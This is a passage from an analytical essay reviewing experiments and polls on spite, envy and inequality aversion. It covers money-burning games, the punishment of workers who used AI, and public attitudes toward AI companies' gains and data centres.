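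The claim is easiest to test when people have earned their unequal amounts. Celse (2021), in *Disadvantageous inequalities, effort and money burning*, studied 184 people who each had less money than their partner and could pay to burn some of the partner's. The partners could not retaliate. For 109 of these people, a computer had drawn the amounts at random. For the other 75, the amounts depended on how many times each person had clicked a mouse in one minute. Burning the maximum of ten units made the two payoffs equal. For example, someone with €4 could give up €1 to destroy €5 of their partner's €8, leaving both with €3.

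In the clicking condition, where the gap was earned, 39 percent burned money, compared with 32 percent in the random condition. The difference was not significant, but if people objected only to unfairness, they should have burned less in the clicking condition. Those who burned also used more units when the gap was earned, 6.41 on average instead of 3.34. Celse suggests that envy is stronger in people who have worked hard and still lost. Grosch and Rau give much the same explanation for their excluded students.

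Celse's experiment is an imperfect test because clicking a mouse is a poor example of merit. The pay scales also depended on randomly assigned roles. Deciders could earn only €4 or €16, while their partners could earn €8, €20 or €32. If the players knew this, the "earned" gaps may have seemed rigged to them.

Zheng, Ye and Luo (2022), in *Sources of Inequality, Pro-social Behavior and Antisocial Behavior*, compared inequality that came from risky choices, luck, effort and competition. Antisocial behaviour rose as the other person got further ahead, but the source of the gap directly affected only prosocial behaviour. Zeballos (2015), in *Getting a Leg Up or Pulling it Down*, had 285 Bolivian dairy farmers earn money by sorting beans from rice, and 55 percent destroyed some of another farmer's earnings at least once. Jeon and Mago note that the more productive farmers were more likely to be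 targets.

Zeballos also describes a real dispute among Bolivian dairy farmers. An ice-cream company offered 5 percent more per kilo for milk with a higher fat content, which takes extra work to produce. Nobody's existing price would have fallen. Many farmers protested that everyone should get the same price, and the company withdrew the bonus. We can't tell how many protesters disliked the price gap and how many doubted they could afford better feed, but they clearly did not accept the bonus as a fair inequality.

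Unfairness often makes destruction worse, and most people will accept a gap if the rules are fair. In Grosch and Rau's fair competition, for example, losers were not significantly more likely to destroy vouchers than winners, and about 70 percent of them destroyed nothing. But a minority will pay to reduce gaps that others have earned, so it is too strong to claim that people don't mind inequality itself.

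Part of the disagreement may also come from treating people as one group. *What Is Fair* (2024), a large experiment in the United States, asked people to choose between paying equal performance equally and paying higher performance more when they could not do both. Many gave up substantial amounts of their own money to have their preferred principle applied, but they differed widely in which principle they preferred.

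### Burning and innovation in Ethiopian villages

People may decide that success is not worth the trouble if their neighbours destroy what they earn. Kebede and Zizzo (2015), in *Social Preferences and Agricultural Innovation*, looked for signs of this in Ethiopia, using a money-burning game with 240 people in four villages and 120 students in Addis Ababa. In each anonymous group of six, three players started with 15 birr and three with 7. After a lottery, they could burn one another's money at a price of 1 to 10, and one randomly chosen player's decisions took effect. Participants took home about 80 birr on average, half of it a fixed fee. This was roughly four days' wages for an unskilled worker, so the stakes were higher than in most laboratory games.

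Players burned only about 8 percent of the money they could have burned, but four in five burned something at some point. They burned more from people who were further ahead of them, as the Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts. Losing money in one stage did not lead them to burn more in the next, so revenge does not seem to have been an important motive.

Kebede and Zizzo then compared the burning with what farmers did on their land. In a 2004 household survey, 150 of the farmers had answered questions about twelve innovations, including fertiliser, improved seeds, irrigation and new crops. On average, they had adopted 3.75 of them. Farmers had adopted fewer innovations where the other players in their village burned more. A farmer's own burning had no consistent relation to adoption. Kebede and Zizzo found the same pattern in their own data from 194 farmers on a second list of three innovations.

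Their explanation is that farmers invest less if they expect envious neighbours to spoil the results. Interviews from the project make this plausible. One farmer said that better technology might raise yields but "also increases the number of enemies one might have". In one village, a man reportedly set fire to his brother's farm after the brother began growing a more profitable cereal. In Zeballos's experiment in Bolivia, farmers who feared other people's envy also put less effort into the sorting task, especially if they ranked near the top.

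Still, the correlation does not prove that envy held innovation back, mainly because the study covered only four villages. It measures neighbours' burning as an average over everyone else in the village, so the figure is nearly the same for all farmers in the same village. For this comparison, the 150 farmers amount to little more than four observations, and any other difference between the villages could have produced the result. Climate might explain it, because the innovations include growing coffee and using irrigation, which are not equally practical everywhere. Poverty might too, because it could make people more destructive, as scarcity may have done in Namibia, and also leave them unable to buy fertiliser.

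Another difficulty is that the 2004 survey came before the games, so the burning can explain the survey answers only if it reflects an older attitude in the village, which nobody measured at the time. Slow progress may also have come first and made people resent anyone who got ahead.

The estimates are too large to take literally. In one of the main regressions, if neighbours burn one percentage point more of both safe money and lottery winnings, a farmer adopts 4.8 fewer innovations, which is more than the average farmer had adopted in total. Estimates this large usually mean that the model is fitting differences between a few places rather than measuring a causal effect.

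A better test would offer new seeds to a few farmers in some villages and to every farmer in others, with many villages assigned at random. If fear of envy holds farmers back, a larger share should accept the seeds where every farmer is offered them, because nobody would stand out. Kebede and Zizzo recommend a similar policy, a "big push" in which many farmers adopt an innovation early on, instead of a few pioneers whom the rest are supposed to follow.

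### Groups and politics

The players in these games mostly decided alone. Bauer and co-authors (2024) compared individual decisions with decisions in a group in joy-of-destruction tasks with more than 10,000 students, adolescents and adults. Jeon and Mago report that destruction rose from roughly 4 percent to 13 percent in groups. Reciprocity and inequality aversion did not explain the increase. Bauer and co-authors attribute it to shared responsibility, which can make each member feel less to blame. Destruction fell markedly when others could see what a member chose, or when members had to justify their choices to the group. Secrecy within the group therefore seems to matter more than membership itself.

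It also matters who the target is. In an earlier experiment by Bauer and co-authors (2018), adolescents in eastern Slovakia could copy destructive behavior they had seen from peers. They were more than twice as likely to do so when the target was Roma as when the target was from their own ethnic group. When the peers had behaved peacefully, this discrimination almost disappeared. But when Simunovic and co-authors sorted people into meaningless groups, they found no significant difference in how people treated insiders and outsiders.

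The effect of group membership on destruction can also depend on income. Gangadharan, Grossman and colleagues found that low-income players targeted people from a different income or social group, whereas high-income players treated everyone alike. According to Jeon and Mago, reminding players of a shared identity substantially reduced destruction among low-income players.

Chowdhury and co-authors (2026) tested the role of politics in an online experiment with over 400 Americans, who could reduce a stranger's income at no cost or risk to themselves. When they knew nothing about the stranger, 11.5 percent did so. Income gaps increased destruction among Republicans but not among Democrats. Information about the stranger's party increased it in both groups, especially among Democrats, who reacted to the party whatever the stranger's income. Republicans reacted to the party only if they had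 no information about income.

These party differences are tentative, because four hundred people is a small sample once divided by party and by what participants knew, and because the destruction was free. Mill and Morgan (2022) instead found that Trump voters were more spiteful overall but did not single out opponents, while Clinton voters were more spiteful towards Trump voters than towards their own side. Both studies found that some people will harm a stranger just for being on the other side politically, which neither envy nor inequality aversion can explain.

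### When the money belongs to everyone

Müller and co-authors (2022) almost eliminated destruction by changing how they presented the money. Participants paid to reduce a fund that the group owned jointly, instead of paying to destroy a partner's money. Jeon and Mago think this presentation makes people notice the total loss.

The price of destruction may explain the result equally well. In Müller and co-authors' game, unlike most of the others, destruction cost the destroyer as much as it cost each of the other players, so envy gave nobody a reason to destroy. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the presentation and keep the price the same. If the price explains the result, calling something common property will not protect it from people who have little stake in it.

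Information about the target can also reduce destruction. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Takahashi and Tanaka let people in Japan pay to reduce donations to businesses that had stayed open against a government request, and many did. When participants learned that a business had taken safety precautions or was close to bankruptcy, destruction fell to its usual level. They seem to have been punishing what they saw as a breach of the rules until they learned of a good reason for it.

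### Learning to dislike inequality

The Slovak adolescents copied destructive acts. Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2024), in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning*, tested whether people can also learn the preference behind such acts. In their first experiment, 200 participants responded to ultimatum game offers that gave them between 10 and 90 cents of a dollar. They then accepted or refused offers on behalf of another person, the "Teacher", and after each decision they saw what the Teacher would have wanted, which the researchers had scripted. Afterwards, participants responded to offers for themselves again.

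For half of the participants, the Teacher usually refused offers that gave the Teacher the smaller share. For the other half, the Teacher also refused offers that gave the Teacher the larger share. Both groups became more likely to refuse low offers made to them, by about 12 to 18 percentage points. Only the second group became more likely to refuse offers in their own favour, by about 9 points for offers of 70 cents and 12 points for offers of 90 cents. They also began to rate such offers as less fair.

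Zhang and colleagues compared several models of how the participants had learned. In the best one, participants worked out how much the Teacher disliked being behind and being ahead, rather than memorising an answer for each offer. They had apparently understood the Teacher's general attitude to inequality.

It is less clear that the participants had adopted this attitude as their own. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, someone who refuses 90 cents to deny a stranger 10 must have a b greater than 90/80, or 1.125, which is above Fehr and Schmidt's limit of 1. The participants may instead have concluded from the Teacher's answers that refusing was proper in this experiment. They faced the same offers again soon after the lesson, with only cents at stake, so the change may not last or carry over to other situations.

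## An experiment on punishing people who use AI

People who let AI do their work may seem not to have earned their pay, even if they broke no rule. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether others would give up money to punish them. They recruited participants in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and ran the experiment in two phases.

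In the first phase, 143 workers counted how often a given emoji appeared in each of five grids. They received £1 for taking part and a bonus of 20 pence for each correct count. Four workers had no help. The others could click a button on each task to see an answer from Gemini, Google's language model, for free. Niszczota and Grützner had chosen only grids that Gemini counted correctly. They recorded how often 89 of the workers clicked, and relied on unchecked self-reports from the other 50.

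In the second phase, 491 people broadly representative of the UK population played a version of the money-burning game. These deciders first looked through the grids to see how hard the task was. They then judged workers who had counted all five grids correctly and so earned the full bonus of £1, or 100 tokens. For each worker, a decider had 40 tokens worth a penny each and could spend up to 20 of them. Every token spent destroyed 5 of the worker's, and the decider gained nothing.

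Each decider judged 13 workers: one with no access to AI, one for each level of recorded use from zero to five tasks, and one for each level of self-reported use. The researchers then carried out one of the 13 decisions, picked at random. The table shows the average share of the bonus that deciders destroyed, with the median in brackets.

| Tasks on which the worker used AI | Recorded use | Self-reported use |
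|---|---|---|
| No access to AI | 9.8% (0%) | – |
| 0 | 9.7% (0%) | 11.5% (0%) |
| 1 | 13.7% (5%) | 14.9% (5%) |
| 2 | 18.1% (10%) | 18.1% (10%) |
| 3 | 24.6% (15%) | 23.8% (10%) |
| 4 | 29.6% (20%) | 28.4% (15%) |
| 5 | 35.8% (20%) | 32.3% (15%) |

Workers who had access to AI but didn't use it lost no more than workers without access. Losses rose with each task on which a worker used AI. The median loss was much lower than the mean because a minority of deciders destroyed a great deal. At least half of deciders destroyed nothing when the worker had not used AI.

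### Why unequal pay cannot explain the rise

All 13 workers had the same perfect score and the same bonus. A decider who cared only about how much each person ended up with would have treated them all alike, whether out of envy, inequality aversion or simple spite. The rise from 10 to 36 percent must therefore come from how the workers had earned the money. Niszczota and Grützner say their results are consistent with inequality aversion as well as with deservingness, but the Fehr–Schmidt formula contains only payoffs, so it doesn't explain the rise.

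The formula does not predict the amounts well either. After spending t tokens, a decider has 40 − t and the worker has 100 − 5t, so spending 15 leaves both with 25. At this rate, someone with an envy weight above 0.25 should spend exactly 15 tokens on every worker, and someone with a lower weight should spend nothing. If seven in ten people had weights above 0.25, as Fehr and Schmidt assumed, even the workers without AI would have lost about half of their bonus, but they lost a tenth. The median decider spent four tokens on a worker who had used AI for everything, which looks more like a fine than an attempt to close the gap, since it left the decider with 36 tokens and the worker with 80.

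Other deciders went well past equality, which was reached when 75 percent of the worker's bonus was destroyed. Spending 20 tokens left the decider with 20 and the worker with no bonus. The paper does not give the share of deciders who went past that point, but the mean and standard deviation for workers who used AI on all five tasks imply that it was at least one in twenty. The true share is probably a good deal higher, since this minimum assumes that everyone else destroyed either nothing or exactly 75 percent.

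The deciders were also better paid than the workers. They received £2.25 for taking part, so before any burning they had £2.65 in total and the workers had £2. Each token a decider spent widened this gap by 4 pence, so someone who disliked gaps in total pay would have burned nothing. But the instructions described the worker's tokens and not the worker's fee, so many deciders probably compared only the tokens.

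### Less effort, or the use of AI?

Each additional task done with AI reduced the worker's bonus by 4 to 6.5 percentage points, so the punishment was roughly proportional to the work avoided. It was also fairly mild, since paying workers only for the tasks they had done unaided would have meant removing 20 points per task, about four times the average.

Deciders' ratings of some of the workers on adjectives such as "lazy" and "capable" support the idea that effort mattered. The more a worker had used AI, the lazier (a correlation of 0.49) and less competent (−0.49) deciders thought the worker was. Deciders also destroyed more of a worker's bonus when they thought the worker was lazier (0.43). But, as Niszczota and Grützner acknowledge, deciders gave these ratings after choosing how much to destroy, so they may have judged workers harshly to justify destroying their bonuses.

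The deciders may also have punished workers because a perfect score obtained with Gemini's help is no evidence of the worker's own ability, or because they disliked AI itself. To separate these motives, the experiment would have needed workers who got the same answers another way, such as from a friend or an answer sheet. If those workers had lost just as much, the use of AI itself would have explained little of the punishment.

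One result does suggest that attitudes to AI matter. Among people who said they often use language models, punishment rose less steeply with the worker's use of AI. They may find such use more legitimate, or may not want to punish what they do themselves. Knowledge of language models and enthusiasm for technology made no significant difference. We shouldn't make much of the contrast between use and knowledge, though, because the two were closely correlated (0.77) and their estimated effects had the same sign.

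If using AI makes people more lenient, punishment should decline as more people use it. A correlation between AI use and leniency doesn't show that use causes leniency, though, because people who already approve of AI are presumably more likely to use it.

### Admitting to AI use

Workers who reported never having used AI lost slightly more than workers whose records showed no use (11.5 percent against 9.7), probably because some deciders doubted the reports. A gap of this size would arise if deciders believed that about 7 percent of these reports were false and treated the workers who made them as if they had used AI on all five tasks.

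The order was reversed for heavy use. Workers who admitted to using AI on every task lost 32.3 percent, while those whose records showed it lost 35.8 percent. Deciders may have given the workers who admitted it some credit for honesty.

Niszczota and Grützner describe the result as a "lose-lose dynamic", in which workers face punishment for using AI and suspicion if they do not. This seems too strong, because the extra loss from suspicion was less than 2 points, while using AI for everything and admitting it brought an extra loss of more than 20. The evidence for suspicion is also weaker than the rest. When the researchers compared different deciders, using only the first group of AI-assisted workers each one saw, the effect of self-reporting zero use was no longer statistically significant. The estimate did not shrink, so this may be because there was less data.

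Workers had a strong incentive to lie about using AI. A worker who had used it on all five tasks could expect to keep about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus by claiming not to have used it. Workers in this experiment had to report something about their AI use, but many people at work can avoid mentioning it.

### Salience, small sums and a task with no stakes

The main weakness of the experiment is that it made AI use hard to ignore. The profiles of the AI-assisted workers in each group differed only in the number of tasks on which they had used AI, and deciders saw six of these profiles in a row. The instructions also asked deciders to "consider that information carefully" when making their decisions. Someone with no strong feelings about AI could have concluded that the researchers expected them to vary their answers with that number.

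In the check that used only the first group of workers, punishment also rose steeply with recorded use, but each decider still saw all six levels of use, so this problem remains. A better test would show each decider only one worker, and the result could be very different. Celse, who compared separate groups, found no significant effect of whether a gap was earned.

The instructions may also have affected how deciders understood the choice. They introduced the task as reviewing other people's performance, and the first decision page asked how many tokens the worker "should be paid out". Some deciders may have thought of themselves as supervisors setting fair pay rather than people destroying a stranger's money. As in Zizzo and Oswald's game, they could only lower the payment. They also had to move the slider before they could choose to spend nothing. That may have inflated destruction in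 general, but it can't explain why destruction rose with AI use.

Deciders spent very little, an average of about 7 pence punishing a worker who had used AI for every task and 2 pence punishing one who had not used it. Since only one decision in 13 counted, the expected cost of destroying an entire bonus was about one and a half pence. The results show that many people will pay a token amount to express disapproval, but not that they would accept a substantial loss to do so.

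Counting emojis is also an artificial task. Nobody benefits from the count, so effort is almost the only thing a worker contributes. When an employer or a patient needs a correct answer, people may care less about how the worker got it. The targets were also fellow workers who had saved themselves a few minutes. Someone who owns shares in an AI company gains far more, and in a different way, so we can't infer much about how deciders would treat a shareholder from how they treated an emoji counter.

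### Other experiments with real money

There seems to be no direct replication yet, but several experiments have tested related behaviour. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies in which 4,956 participants consistently paid workers less if the workers had used AI, both in hypothetical cases and with real payments to gig workers. The pay cuts were explained by how much effort participants thought the worker had made and how far they saw the worker as the source of the main ideas. Workers who kept control of the creative part of a task recovered most of the lost pay.

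These studies cover many more kinds of work than counting emojis, so the pattern is more likely to be general. But they are weaker evidence that people are willing to harm others, because paying a worker less usually saves the payer money.

For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 people on the freelance platform Upwork to categorise blurry images with the help of AI recommendations that were right 85 percent of the time. Later, 93 of them scored profiles of other workers, which listed each worker's accuracy and reliance on AI. These evaluators earned more if the workers they scored highly did well in a second session of the same task, again with AI. Even so, they took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of reliance on AI, while adding about one point for each percentage point of accuracy. A worker whose reliance on AI was 30 percentage points higher had to be about 11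 percentage points more accurate to get the same score.

Of the 70 scorers with a clear pattern, 69 marked AI use down, even though they had an incentive to ignore anything that did not predict accuracy. They may have resented AI use, or they may have expected heavy users to do worse. Workers anticipated the penalty. When they knew that an evaluator could see their reliance on AI, they followed its recommendations less often, and their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent.

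The evidence from bargaining is weaker. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues had people play five economic games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided on behalf of a real person, who received the resulting payoff. People trusted and cooperated less when ChatGPT made the other player's decision. In the ultimatum game, they offered less when ChatGPT would respond (4.53 on average) than when the person would (4.81). But a lower offer leaves the proposer with more money if the responder accepts it, so it isn't necessarily a sign of resentment.

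A better measure is the lowest offer that people would accept, because refusing costs them money. It was 4.17 when ChatGPT had made the offer and 4.12 when a person had, a statistically significant but tiny difference. Participants were also about equally generous whether their partner had chosen to let ChatGPT decide or a random draw had assigned the decision to it. If they had resented people for taking a shortcut, they should have been less generous when the partner had chosen to use ChatGPT. Dvorak and colleagues found that participants did not react adversely when they could not tell whether ChatGPT was involved, even though they expected others to use it.

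Delegating a bargaining decision saves very little work, which may be why people did not punish it. *Inequality Aversion in AI-Assisted Routine and Creative Work* (Campigotto, Gsottbauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned experiment that should help show when AI use makes pay seem undeserved. Pairs of workers will either count zeros or write a short story for children, and the better performer will provisionally get €6 and the other nothing. An outside spectator can then redistribute the money. In the AI conditions, the spectator will know which worker relied more on AI. The researchers expect AI to make spectators redistribute more for stories, where it may look like cheating, but not for counting, where it may look like a sensible tool. However, deciders in the emoji experiment punished AI use in a counting task, which is some reason to doubt the second prediction.

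## Surveys on equal shares and on who gains from AI

Experimenters can usually let people destroy only a few pounds or euros, far less than is at stake in medicine or in the ownership of AI companies. Surveys can ask about these larger stakes, although people give up nothing when they answer.

### Lives and life satisfaction

In 1996, Ubel and co-authors asked prospective jurors, medical ethicists and experts in medical decision-making to choose a screening test for people at low risk of colon cancer. The budget would cover either a cheap test for everyone, which would save 1,000 lives, or a better test for half the population, which would save 1,100. Fifty-six percent of the jurors chose the cheap test, as did 53 percent of the ethicists and 41 percent of the decision experts.

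Many people would therefore give up 100 lives for equal access. Half the population gains from that choice, so it is not levelling down, in which some people lose and nobody gains. If both halves face the same risk, the cheap test saves 500 lives in each, while the better test saves 1,100 in one half and none in the other. Compared with the better test, the cheap one saves 600 fewer lives in one half and 500 more in the other. Anyone who gives slightly more weight to the half that would otherwise get nothing could choose the cheap test without envy or spite.

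Treatments that slow ageing raise a similar problem, because the rich might be able to buy extra decades of life. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey about treatments that would let people live to 120, about two thirds of Americans expected that only the wealthy would have access. Nearly eight in ten thought that everyone who wanted the treatments should be able to get them. Someone who would ban the treatments unless everyone could have them might give both answers, but so might someone who would just like them to be cheap.

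*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) compared people's dislike of inequality with their dislike of risk. The researchers described five lives to 300 people in the UK. In the best life, A, a person loves their job, sees a lot of their family and plays sport almost every day. In the worst, E, a person is too ill to work, always lonely and often short of money. Participants typically rated the lives 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 out of 10 for life satisfaction.

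Participants then made two kinds of choice. In a medical decision about themselves, they chose between a life such as C for certain and a gamble between the better life B and the worse life D. As policymakers, they chose between giving everyone C and a policy that gave some people B and others D. The researchers told them that the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would gain or lose. The chance of the worse outcome started at one half and fell in steps until the participant accepted the gamble or the unequal policy.

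When death was not a possible outcome, the typical participant accepted a personal gamble with a 1 in 5 chance of losing, but not one with a 1 in 2 chance. For the unequal policy, the typical participant accepted a 1 in 10 chance of the worse outcome, but not a 1 in 5 chance. 79 percent were averse to personal risk, 87 percent were averse to inequality in society, and 73 percent were more averse to inequality than to risk. Political views made no measurable difference.

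People who don't know where they will end up face the same odds in both kinds of choice, so something else must explain their extra caution about the policy. It could be a dislike of inequality or, as Cooper and colleagues mention, a reluctance to gamble with other people's lives. The experiment also can't separate a dislike of inequality from concern for the worst-off, because the unequal policy always left the losers worse off than the equal one would have. We can therefore learn little from it about a future in which everyone gains and a few people gain far more.

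Cooper and colleagues also used the choices to estimate how much average life satisfaction people would give up for complete equality. The UK average is 7.45. By one calculation, half of the participants would prefer a country where everyone was at 5.69, and by another, the level is 6.53. These amounts are uncertain because they depend on how people respond to very small probabilities, which most people overweight. After a standard correction for this, the largest loss people would accept falls from 1.76 points to 0.74.

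### Expecting others to gain

In an Economist/YouGov poll described in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 percent of Americans thought AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone. Of these people, 69 percent were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects on society. Of those who expected shared gains, 55 percent were optimistic. In the whole sample, 51 percent were pessimistic, which implies that only about one in five of those who did not consider shared gains unlikely were pessimistic.

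These figures do not establish that people reject AI because they expect its gains to be unequal. Fear of losing work had a similar relation to pessimism. Three quarters of those who were very worried about their jobs were pessimistic, compared with about a third of those who were not worried at all. Some people may also have a low opinion of AI and give a gloomy answer to every question about it. "Everyone" includes the respondent, so people who expect no gains for themselves have a selfish reason to be pessimistic.

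Other polls suggest that self-interest is not the only reason. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57 percent of Americans think AI is bad for society and 49 percent think it is bad for them personally, so at least 8 percent must think it is bad for society but not for themselves. In the same poll, 54 percent saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality, with similar majorities at every income level, so this worry is not confined to people with low incomes. More people saw a high risk of hacking (73 percent), job losses (65 percent) and people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62 percent).

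Inequality between countries is a useful case because Americans would mostly be on the richer side of it. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 51 percent expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and only 7 percent expect it to narrow the gap. However, 43 percent say it is extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect a wider gap (60 percent against 45) and less likely to consider American leadership important (34 against 54). Pew did not ask whether a wider gap would be bad, and some people who expect one may be content to be ahead.

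### Taking a share of AI companies

Polls on redistribution measure more directly what people want. In its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), Verasight asked 1,690 Americans about a bill that would require AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Verasight told half of the respondents that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed the bill, and 64 percent of them supported it. It told the other half only that "a Senator" had proposed it, and 69 percent supported it. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 82 percent of Democrats, 77 percent of independents and 59 percent of Republicans supported the bill when Sanders was not named. Support was roughly even across income levels.

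The question had no neutral option and mentioned no drawbacks, such as a fall in investment, so these figures probably overstate how firm the support is. Only 21 percent strongly supported the unnamed version. The general idea also has some support within the industry. Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Sanders that the public should have equity in AI companies but that he could not support a 50 percent stake.

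*The Just Report*, from Just Capital, a non-profit that polls the public about business, describes a survey in which 65 percent of Americans said everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. Most groups preferred a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits, while the youngest respondents leaned towards public ownership and investment in retraining and AI safety. Just Capital does not give the sample size or the exact question, so we should treat the figure as approximate.

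Every motive in this debate could explain support for these plans. A transfer of stock gives self-interested people free wealth, reduces inequality for people who dislike it, and takes money from the owners, which would please spiteful people. To tell these motives apart, a pollster could ask whether people would still support the bill if it destroyed half of the owners' wealth and gave the public nothing. The preference for cash suggests that people mainly want a share for themselves, but every option Just Capital describes puts the money to some use, so respondents couldn't choose simply to take it away.

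The Verasight survey also found that 37 percent of respondents thought AI companies did more harm than good, while 27 percent thought the opposite. The share who saw more harm than good was 40 percent for oil and gas companies, 51 percent for social media companies and 75 percent for tobacco companies, so AI companies do not attract unusual hostility. Only 25 percent of respondents said AI companies had hurt them financially, so most supporters of the stock transfer can't have been seeking compensation for a loss they had already suffered, although they may have been expecting one.

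Many people also doubt the companies' intentions. In the same survey, 43 percent thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9 percent thought they were designed mainly to protect the public. A poll by CBS News (2026) found that large majorities believe AI companies promote the technology to give themselves more power and to replace workers. Someone who believes this could support a transfer because they think the companies do not deserve their gains, even if they do not mind inequality in general.

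### What money would not replace

People may also refuse a richer future because they would lose something that money can't buy. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the United States, Denmark and India. The study, which Google DeepMind supported, asked workers what mattered to them in their jobs and how large a guaranteed income would persuade them to leave. A fifth said they would stay even if they could get 120 percent of their current pay for not working.

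Jacobs sorted the workers by what they valued most. About a third valued the work itself, 26 percent pay and benefits, 23 percent the company of others, and 17 percent status or recognition. Those who valued status were the easiest to persuade. Their median price was 60 percent of current pay, compared with 70 percent for those who valued pay most and 80 percent for those who valued the work itself. We might expect the opposite if people who care about status were especially attached to their place above others.

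Jacobs suggests that a guaranteed income would let status-driven workers look for recognition elsewhere, and 55 percent of them said they would move on to other formal work, such as starting a business. This doesn't show that they are indifferent to rank, because the survey measured status with a single item about "social status or recognition from others", and wanting recognition is different from wanting others to have less. The offer also concerned the worker's own income and did not involve anyone else becoming richer.

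Support for redistribution was strongest among people who worked mainly for pay. This is only a correlation, but an interest in money explains it more easily than a concern with rank does. The workers who would refuse 120 percent of their pay might oppose AI taking their jobs even if they were paid generously, and an observer who looked only at incomes could mistake their attachment to their work for spite.

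### Why people oppose data centres

Opposition to data centres, the buildings that house the computers for AI, is a more practical test because it can stop projects. In March 2026, 71 percent of Americans opposed building one in their area, including 48 percent strongly, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. By comparison, 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant.

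In April, Gallup asked people to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources, with 18 percent naming water and 18 percent energy. Among other reasons, 22 percent mentioned quality of life, 20 percent the cost of living, 16 percent pollution and 14 percent a generally negative view of AI (The Washington Times, 2026). Gallup's summary mentions no objections to the owners' profits.

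We can't take these answers entirely at face value. Few people would tell a pollster that they want a company to lose money, and some may not know their own motives. Complaints about unequal gains are also more common when a pollster suggests them. When Climate Power (2026), a campaign group, tested a list of objections, the statement that data centres benefit large tech companies more than the surrounding community scored 53 percent, about the same as objections about land use (52 percent) and air pollution (51 percent). People could agree with that statement out of envy or because they thought their community was getting a bad deal.

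Researchers can also look for motives by seeing which beliefs go with opposition. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans who predicted how a large data centre would affect their area. Their view of its effect on local quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor, including electricity prices, pollution and jobs. But "quality of life" is vague, and people who dislike data centres for any reason, including resentment, may say one would make it worse.

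For the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), researchers at the University of Virginia surveyed more than 3,200 Americans. They asked the 2,642 who did not support a local data centre how large a one-time tax rebate, negotiated by a tech company for all local residents, would persuade them. The median answer was $10,000, but 22 percent wanted more than $1 million, and some said that no amount would be enough.

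People with strong spite towards the company would want far more than $10,000. Suppose the data centre would earn its owner $100 million. Someone with a spite weight of 0.2, the point at which a person would pay $1 to make a stranger lose $5, would want $20 million before agreeing to it. This assumes that people think about the company's profit, which the question did not mention, and that their spite grows in proportion to it. Both assumptions may be wrong. Still, the $10,000 price suggests that most opponents would let the company gain if they were paid for the nuisance.

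It is harder to tell why nearly a fifth of everyone surveyed wanted more than $1 million. Some may have been spiteful, but others may have objected on principle, distrusted the offer or named a high price to bargain. The median price rose from $10,000 for households earning under $75,000 to $50,000 for those earning over $150,000. If opposition came mainly from poorer people's resentment, poorer households should have asked for more than richer ones. But $10,000 is also worth more to poorer people, so their lower price could hide some resentment.

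Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports another sign that opponents respond to practical terms. In an October poll, support for statewide bans on new data centres softened when AI companies promised to pay for related electricity costs and reduce the local environmental impact. In *What's in It for Me?*, Sagatelova and Becker (2026) describe an online focus group of 100 swing voters, who thought that someone would benefit from data centres, but not them. Most were also open to new ones if their communities would actually get the promised benefits. One said of the companies, "Their earnings need to be shared." We can't judge from a focus group how common these views are, but the responses show how people connect their own costs with somebody else's gains.

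### Local nuisance or judgement of an industry

Narrow self-interest does not explain all of the opposition to data centres. In a May poll by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, only 8 percent of people who opposed data centres knew of one near their home. This is weak evidence, because people can object to a nuisance before it arrives. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* reports that 49 percent of respondents supported a temporary ban on building new data centres anywhere, while only 34 percent opposed one near their own home. At least 15 percent therefore supported a general ban without opposing a local data centre, which is stronger evidence.

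Local opposition was also much lower than Gallup's 71 percent. One reason may be that about a quarter of Milltown's respondents took neither side, whereas Gallup asked people to choose between degrees of support and opposition.

Opponents of data centres may be judging AI as a whole. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reports an experiment that compared data centres with landfills, warehouses and nuclear power plants. It concludes that people judge the other facilities on their own merits but judge a data centre proposal by their view of the AI industry. In Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026), Seb Wride of the polling firm Public First also attributes the growth of opposition partly to concern about AI in general.

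Other evidence, however, suggests that opposition to local data centers reflects more than people's views of AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that this opposition rose by 12 percentage points within months, to 61 percent, while broader views of AI stayed stable. Sagatelova and Becker think that distrust of large corporations and government explains more of the opposition than feelings about AI do.

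Opposition to data centres need not be spite, even when it reflects a judgement of the AI industry. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years. Someone who fears for their own job or other people's has an ordinary reason to want fewer data centres.

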